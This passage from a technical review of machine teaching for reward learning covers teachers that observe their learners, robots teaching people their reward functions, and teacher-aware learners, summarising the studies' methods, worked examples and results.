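Observing can also fail to help when the learner is unpredictable. Suppose the learner keeps every reward consistent with its demonstrations and acts on any one of those rewards. In the worst case, it picks a bad reward whenever one is left, so the teacher has to rule out all the bad ones. Even if the teacher watches the learner, this takes at least as many demonstrations as the smallest teaching set contains, because with fewer, some bad reward would still fit. If the learner doesn't always pick a bad reward when one is left, watching can reduce the number of demonstrations. The learner might pick a good reward early, and the teacher could then stop.

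If the learner changes its reward as little as possible, the teacher can also tell from the current reward which lesson the learner needs. A learner that already dislikes grass but not pedestrians can skip the lesson at A. In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) study interactive teaching of learners that always return a hypothesis consistent with the examples so far. They prove better bounds for learners that prefer hypotheses close to their current one, and for learners that choose at random, than for learners that choose as badly as possible. Their results concern general hypotheses and examples, so applying them to rewards and demonstrations is an analogy.

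### A teacher that has misjudged its learner

Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, measured the value of observing with a much simpler learner, which has to estimate the average of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It starts with a guess μ₀ and a level of confidence τ₀ in that guess, and it gives each new example a weight of τ. If the teacher knows all three, it can teach the true average μ* with one example:

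x = μ* + (τ₀ / τ) · (μ* − μ₀)

Suppose the average rent in a city is $1,000. The learner starts with an estimate of $700 and gives it the same weight as one example. Showing the learner a rent of $1,300 brings its estimate to exactly $1,000.

Suppose the learner's first guess was really $600. The same example brings it to $950. The teacher believes it has finished and shows $1,000 from then on, which leaves an error of $100/(n + 1) after n examples. That is $10 after nine examples and $1 after 99, and it never reaches zero. Melo and colleagues find the same slow rate when the teacher misjudges the learner's confidence. A learner that uses a different update from the one the teacher assumes also reaches the target only in the limit.

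The teacher can fix this with one question. After the first example, the teacher asks for the learner's estimate, which is $950, and then shows a rent of $1,100. The learner's estimate now counts as much as two examples, so the new average is $1,000. In a simulation with noisy answers and a wrong initial guess, four examples with questions reduced the error as much as 20 examples without them.

But the teacher treats each noisy answer as exact and corrects for it in full, so almost all the error in the answer passes to the learner. If the answers are typically $10 off, the learner's estimate stays about $10 off throughout the course. With a teacher that never asks, the learner's error falls to $10 after nine examples and keeps shrinking. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the noise fades over time. A teacher could also avoid it by combining each answer with its own prediction,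 which would still help if the noise stayed the same.

They then tried the method on 62 engineering students, who had to estimate the average rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed American city. In each round, for up to 30 rounds, the students made a guess and then saw a rent. One group saw rents that depended on their latest guess, and another saw random rents. For the third group, the teacher used the first three guesses to infer what the students believed at the start and ignored the rest.

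The first group's errors were significantly smaller than the other two groups' after both 8 and 30 rounds. The third group did only a little better than the group with random rents. A carefully planned course therefore helped little when it was based on a wrong model of the student, even though the teacher had briefly observed each student first.

This experiment separates the effect of sequencing from the effect of observing the learner more cleanly than any of the IRL experiments. But its teacher could make up a rent of almost any size to cancel the student's error, while an IRL teacher may see exactly what is wrong with the learner and have no real drive that corrects it.

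### Evidence from IRL

Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, study an IRL learner with its own constraints, such as a driver who refuses to use motorways. The learner matches the teacher's feature expectations as closely as its constraints allow. A teacher that doesn't know the constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than one that ignores them. They therefore let the teacher observe the learner's feature expectations in each round and adapt its demonstrations. The learner computes its policy from the latest demonstrations instead of making a small update to its old weights. The teacher therefore benefits from what it learns about the constraints, and the order of the lessons matters much less.

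In Zayanov and colleagues' driving experiment, the ratio rule worked faster when the teacher knew more about the learner. But the experiment included no teacher that applied the rule to a simulated learner without observing the real one, so it can't show how much of the improvement over random teaching would remain without observation.

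## Learners who are people, and learners who know they are being taught

Nearly all the learners so far have been programs. A human learner may forget an earlier lesson, but can also ask why the teacher chose one demonstration over another and learn from the answer.

### Teaching people a robot's reward

The main experiments with human learners reverse the usual roles. A robot gives the demonstrations, and a person has to infer its reward function well enough to predict what it will do. For example, an engineer who certifies a delivery robot needs to know when it will drive through mud. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) explains why the robot doesn't simply tell people the reward weights. People find it hard to work out the best behaviour from numbers, and some features, such as aggressive driving, are hard to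 define.

Their first attempt, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adapted SCOT, which assumes the learner draws every logical conclusion from the demonstrations. They showed human learners the demonstrations in order of increasing informativeness, a form of what educators call scaffolding. It produced no significant learning gains.

In the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues changed how the robot estimates what a person learns from a demonstration. Standard IRL compares the robot's route with routes that differ by one action and then follow the robot's best policy. Some of these alternatives, such as a route that avoids mud on the way out and drives through it later, make little sense to a person. The new method compares the robot's route with the one the person probably expects.

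Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each move and 3 for driving through mud. The robot first makes a detour of two extra moves around some mud, so the person learns that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two moves. The person may now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. The robot therefore chooses a map where the detour would take four extra moves, and drives through the mud. The second demonstration shows that the penalty for mud is at most as large as the penalty for four moves.

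To find such demonstrations, the robot samples weights from those the person might still believe in. For each sample and each map, it works out the route the person would predict and derives an inequality from the difference between that route and its own. It then shows the demonstration whose inequalities rule out the most weights. Like the ratio rule, this method favours demonstrations that the learner doesn't expect, but the robot simulates those expectations and never checks them against the real person's.

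Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and divided them equally among four groups. Each person learned three tasks from five to seven demonstrations per task. One task involved the delivery robot. In the other two, a robot crossed tiles that carried penalties or could ride a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Abstract shapes replaced the mud and the skateboard so that people couldn't guess the rewards from everyday knowledge. Participants were told which features mattered. After the demonstrations, they predicted the robot's best route on six new maps.

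Two groups saw demonstrations chosen with the one-action alternatives, and two saw demonstrations chosen with the simulated person's expectations. Within each pair, one group learned about a few features at a time. These are the shares of correct predictions:

| Alternatives used to choose demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes | All at once | 91% | 39% |
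| One-action changes | Gradually | 88% | 35% |
| Person's likely expectations | All at once | 75% | 42% |
| Person's likely expectations | Gradually | 91% | 45% |

On average, the new method raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% and lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Its overall effect was not significant, and people found it more tiring. The drop in scores on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw all the features at once. Introducing features gradually had no significant effect across the whole study, but it may have prevented the new method from overwhelming people.

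All four sets of demonstrations ruled out the same share of possible weights by the end. A learner that remembered and combined every inequality would therefore have scored the same in all four groups. People's scores differed between the groups, so a measure of the information in a set of demonstrations can't fully predict what people will learn from it.

This study did not test adapting to individuals, because everyone in a group received demonstrations planned for the same simulated person. Lee and colleagues suggested that the first demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected, and proposed adjusting later lessons to each person's test results.

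### Tests between the lessons

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) carried out this proposal in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their robot still begins with a planned course, but it groups the demonstrations into short lessons and tests the person after each one. If the person predicts the wrong route, the robot shows the correct one, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and keeps testing until the person answers correctly.

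The robot needs a model of the person that still works when the person's answers contradict the lessons. After the two mud demonstrations, a perfectly logical learner would believe that crossing a patch of mud is as bad as making between two and four moves. If a real person then predicts a five-move detour around one patch of mud, no weights fit both the lessons and the answer.

Lee and colleagues solve this with a particle filter, a large collection of possible reward weights. Each set of weights, called a particle, has a score for how likely the person is to believe it. A demonstration leaves the relative scores of the particles that agree with it unchanged. It lowers the scores of the others by an amount that grows exponentially with their distance from agreement, but doesn't remove them at once. When the person predicts the five-move detour, the relative scores of particles that give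 mud a large penalty can therefore rise again. The robot uses the updated collection to predict what the person will expect next. If an answer conflicts with nearly all the particles, the filter starts again with new ones.

In the user study, this method reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is how much less reward an answer earns than the robot's best route, so it measures much the same thing as the value gap.

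Here the teaching did respond to each person, but the method combines tests, corrections, extra demonstrations and an updated model of the learner, and the 43% is the result for the whole combination. People also remember more when a teacher tests them, which is one reason Lee and colleagues included tests. To isolate the value of adaptation, an experiment would have to give some people the same number of tests, corrections and extra demonstrations, but choose them based on another person's answers.

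In a later thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) used the same kind of particle filter to plan a fixed course for all participants, then sorted them by how they reasoned. Those whose reasoning resembled IRL predicted the robot's behaviour best. This suggests that the learner model suits some people better than others, although people who reason this way may be better at the task for other reasons.

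Narayan also had people correct wrong demonstrations and explain their predictions aloud, and found that this helped them remember the robot's policy. The teachers in earlier sections could not use this method, because they could only show their own behaviour. A gradient learner would also treat a wrong demonstration as a good one.

### Learning from the demonstrations the teacher did not choose

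The plain gradient learner treats a chosen demonstration as a random sample of the teacher's behaviour. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) designed a learner that accounts for the teacher having chosen the example. In each round, the teacher picks one example from a small pool, and the learner sees that example and at least one the teacher rejected. The learner then estimates which target weights would have led a helpful teacher to make that choice.

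The teacher follows an approximate version of the omniscient rule and assumes that it has a plain learner. The learner knows this rule, but not the target. For a maximum-entropy learner, the update has two steps. The first is the plain one,

λ̃ = λ_t + η · d(ξ_t)

where d is, as before, the features shown minus the features expected. The second step compares the chosen demonstration with the pool:

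λ_{t+1} = λ̃ + 2βη² · ( d(ξ_t) − Σ_ξ q(ξ) · d(ξ) )

In this step the learner recalculates every d using the weights λ̃. The number q(ξ) is the probability that a helpful teacher would choose ξ if λ̃ were the target. It is proportional to the exponential of β times the score

2η · ( loss of ξ at λ_t − loss of ξ at λ̃ ) − η² · ‖d(ξ)‖²

where the loss is minus the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, and this last d uses the old weights λ_t. The parameter β says how reliably the learner expects the teacher to choose the best example. At β = 0 the second step disappears and the learner is a plain one.

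The two-road example shows when the comparison helps. The learner starts at (0, 0), the target is (−1, −2), and η and β are both 1.

| Teacher's choice | Example passed over | Plain learner | Teacher-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road from A | Grass from A | (−0.50, 0) | (−1.04, 0) |
| Clear road from B | Clear road from A | (0, −0.50) | (0.39, −0.80) |

In the first row, the teacher could have shown a drive over the grass but didn't. The learner takes this as further evidence against grass, so one lesson brings the grass weight almost exactly to its target. The plain learner would need between two and three lessons.

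In the second row, both examples are good driving, and the teacher chose B because the pedestrian weight is further from its target. The teacher-aware learner improves its pedestrian weight faster, but it also takes the teacher's decision not to show A as a sign that grass is desirable. It ends up 1.84 from the target, slightly further than the plain learner at 1.80.

### What the theorem promises

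Yuan and colleagues describe their teacher-aware learner as provably faster than a plain one. Their first theorem covers a single round in which both learners start with the same weights. It assumes, among other things, that at λ̃ the chosen example points more towards the target than the runner-up does. Under these assumptions, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress as the plain one if β is large enough.

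The second row of the table meets these conditions except for the size of β. Raising β from 1 to 10 puts the teacher-aware learner ahead, but only by about 0.002. A learner with a large β assigns a probability close to 1 to the teacher choosing this example, so the second step shrinks towards zero. The proof uses this shrinkage to rule out overshooting. The theorem therefore guarantees that a sufficiently large β does no harm, but it gives no minimum gain.

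A corollary extends the comparison to a whole course, showing that the teacher-aware learner converges no more slowly than the plain learner, up to a chosen error. It assumes the condition that Liu and colleagues use to rule out traps for a greedy teacher. That condition failed in the earlier example with three starts, so it can't be taken for granted in IRL. The corollary also gives no convergence rate of its own, logarithmic or otherwise.

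### Experiments with helpful and unhelpful teachers

In simulations of IRL, the teacher-aware learner did much better than a plain learner with the same kind of teacher. The task was an 8-by-8 grid with a separate reward for each cell, and the teacher chose from 20 state-action pairs in each round. The teacher-aware learner also did much better in regression and classification, even when it saw only one example that the teacher had not chosen.

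The gain in the IRL test is hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues drew the 20 pairs at random from all possible states and actions, so many were presumably bad moves. That setup resembles the first row of the table, where the comparison is most informative. A teacher that can only demonstrate its own good driving would give the learner less to compare.

The learners could also take steps of different sizes. With the published settings of η = 0.001 and β = 25,000, the multiplier on the second step is 50 times the multiplier on the first. The plain learner kept the step size of 0.001, so some of its disadvantage may come from taking very small steps. Comparing the learners, each with its own best step size, would settle this.

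Larger steps can't explain everything, because the teacher's choices also contained usable information. When the teacher deliberately chose the least helpful example, a plain learner barely improved, but a learner that knew this and used a negative β still learned steadily.

Yuan and colleagues then asked 20 university students to teach both kinds of learner on 5-by-5 grids. In each round, a student saw the learner's current reward estimates and chose whichever of ten arrows seemed most helpful. Each arrow showed the learner where to go from one cell. The teacher-aware learner ended closer to the true rewards and collected more reward than the other learner, and the differences were significant on every measure. It learned less from the students than from the program, which chose examples by the rule the learner assumed.

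When a program chose the arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its whole advantage over the plain one, and its results varied much more. The first row of the table shows why. If chance alone decides whether the learner sees the clear road or the grass, the plain learner's weight moves up or down by 0.5, and the teacher-aware learner's by 1.04. After one unlucky lesson, the plain learner drives onto the grass 62% of the time and the teacher-aware learner 74% of the time. An attacker who poisons the demonstrations could also exploit the teacher-aware learner's trust in its teacher.

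Human teachers adapt to the learner, so their choices are neither random nor consistent. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots and found that teachers changed their strategy as they watched the robot, for example by simplifying their demonstrations when it succeeded. Some exaggerated their movements or changed their timing in response to a robot's gaze, even though the robot was following a script and learning nothing. A learner that assumes one fixed selection rule will therefore misinterpret some of a person's choices, and people will choose worse lessons if they misunderstand the learner.

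### A learner that corrects the teacher

The learner can reduce the second problem by telling the teacher what it already knows. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027, released August 2026) study a robot with several teachers. One family member might teach it where the forks go, and another might later teach it about the mugs. When the first teacher returns, she doesn't know about the mug lesson and may repeat it.

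In this work the teacher shows ordered pairs instead of demonstrations, such as two table settings of which the first is better. Each pair constrains the reward weights with an inequality. The teacher models the learner as a collection of weights that the learner might still consider possible, and updates this model only when it gives a pair or hears from the learner. The learner keeps its own copy of the model, so it has a belief about what the teacher believes about it, which psychologists call second-order theory of mind (ToM-2).

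Mirenzi and Admoni call the difference between the teacher's model and the learner's real belief drift, and measure it in bits:

D = log₂( size of the set of weights in the teacher's model / size of the learner's real set )

Suppose one teacher gives a pair that rules out three quarters of the learner's remaining weights. A second teacher who missed the lesson will overestimate the size of the remaining set by a factor of four, so D is 2 bits. If the second teacher chooses a pair that seems to supply b bits, the learner receives at least b − D bits, and the rest may repeat information it already has. This calculation assumes that each pair completely rules out the weights that disagree with it.

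The learner corrects the teacher's outdated model with an understanding statement, which is also an ordered pair. In a simple version, the statement summarises the learner's average belief. In the ToM-2 version, the learner selects, among the statements that fit its belief, the one that removes the most drift from the teacher's model. In a two-dimensional example with 2 bits of drift, the ToM-2 statement removes all of it, while the average-belief statement removes 0.68 bits.

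In simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. Success meant an average alignment of 0.8 between the weights that the learner considered possible and the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of weights, so the last column follows from the one before it:

| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds per weight | Rounds for 20 weights |
|---|---|---|
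| The learner | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers with an exact model of the learner | 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers without statements | 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers with ToM-2 statements | 0.95 | 19 |

The statements recovered about half of the loss caused by drift. Average-belief statements helped with 10 weights but not with 20 or more. Even without statements, teaching took fewer rounds than letting the learner choose its own questions. But the simulated teachers updated their models exactly as the learner assumed, which people might not do.

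Mirenzi and Admoni tested the statements with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person gave 8 of the 16 lessons in each course, alternating with a computer co-teacher whose lessons were hidden. Everyone taught once without statements, once with average-belief statements and once with ToM-2 statements.

The robot's final weights were closest to the true ones with ToM-2 statements. The average improvement was 0.30 standard deviations over no statements and 0.24 over average-belief statements. If the differences between courses followed a bell curve, about 62% of people would get a better result with ToM-2 statements than with none.

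The final weights also depend on the co-teacher, which always had access to exactly what the robot had learned. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore measured how much regret people removed in their own rounds. ToM-2 statements beat no statements by 0.24 standard deviations on this measure, but their lead of 0.07 over average-belief statements was not significant. People taught better when the robot told them something about what it had learned, but the study doesn't show that tailoring the statement to their own mistaken beliefs about the robot helped.
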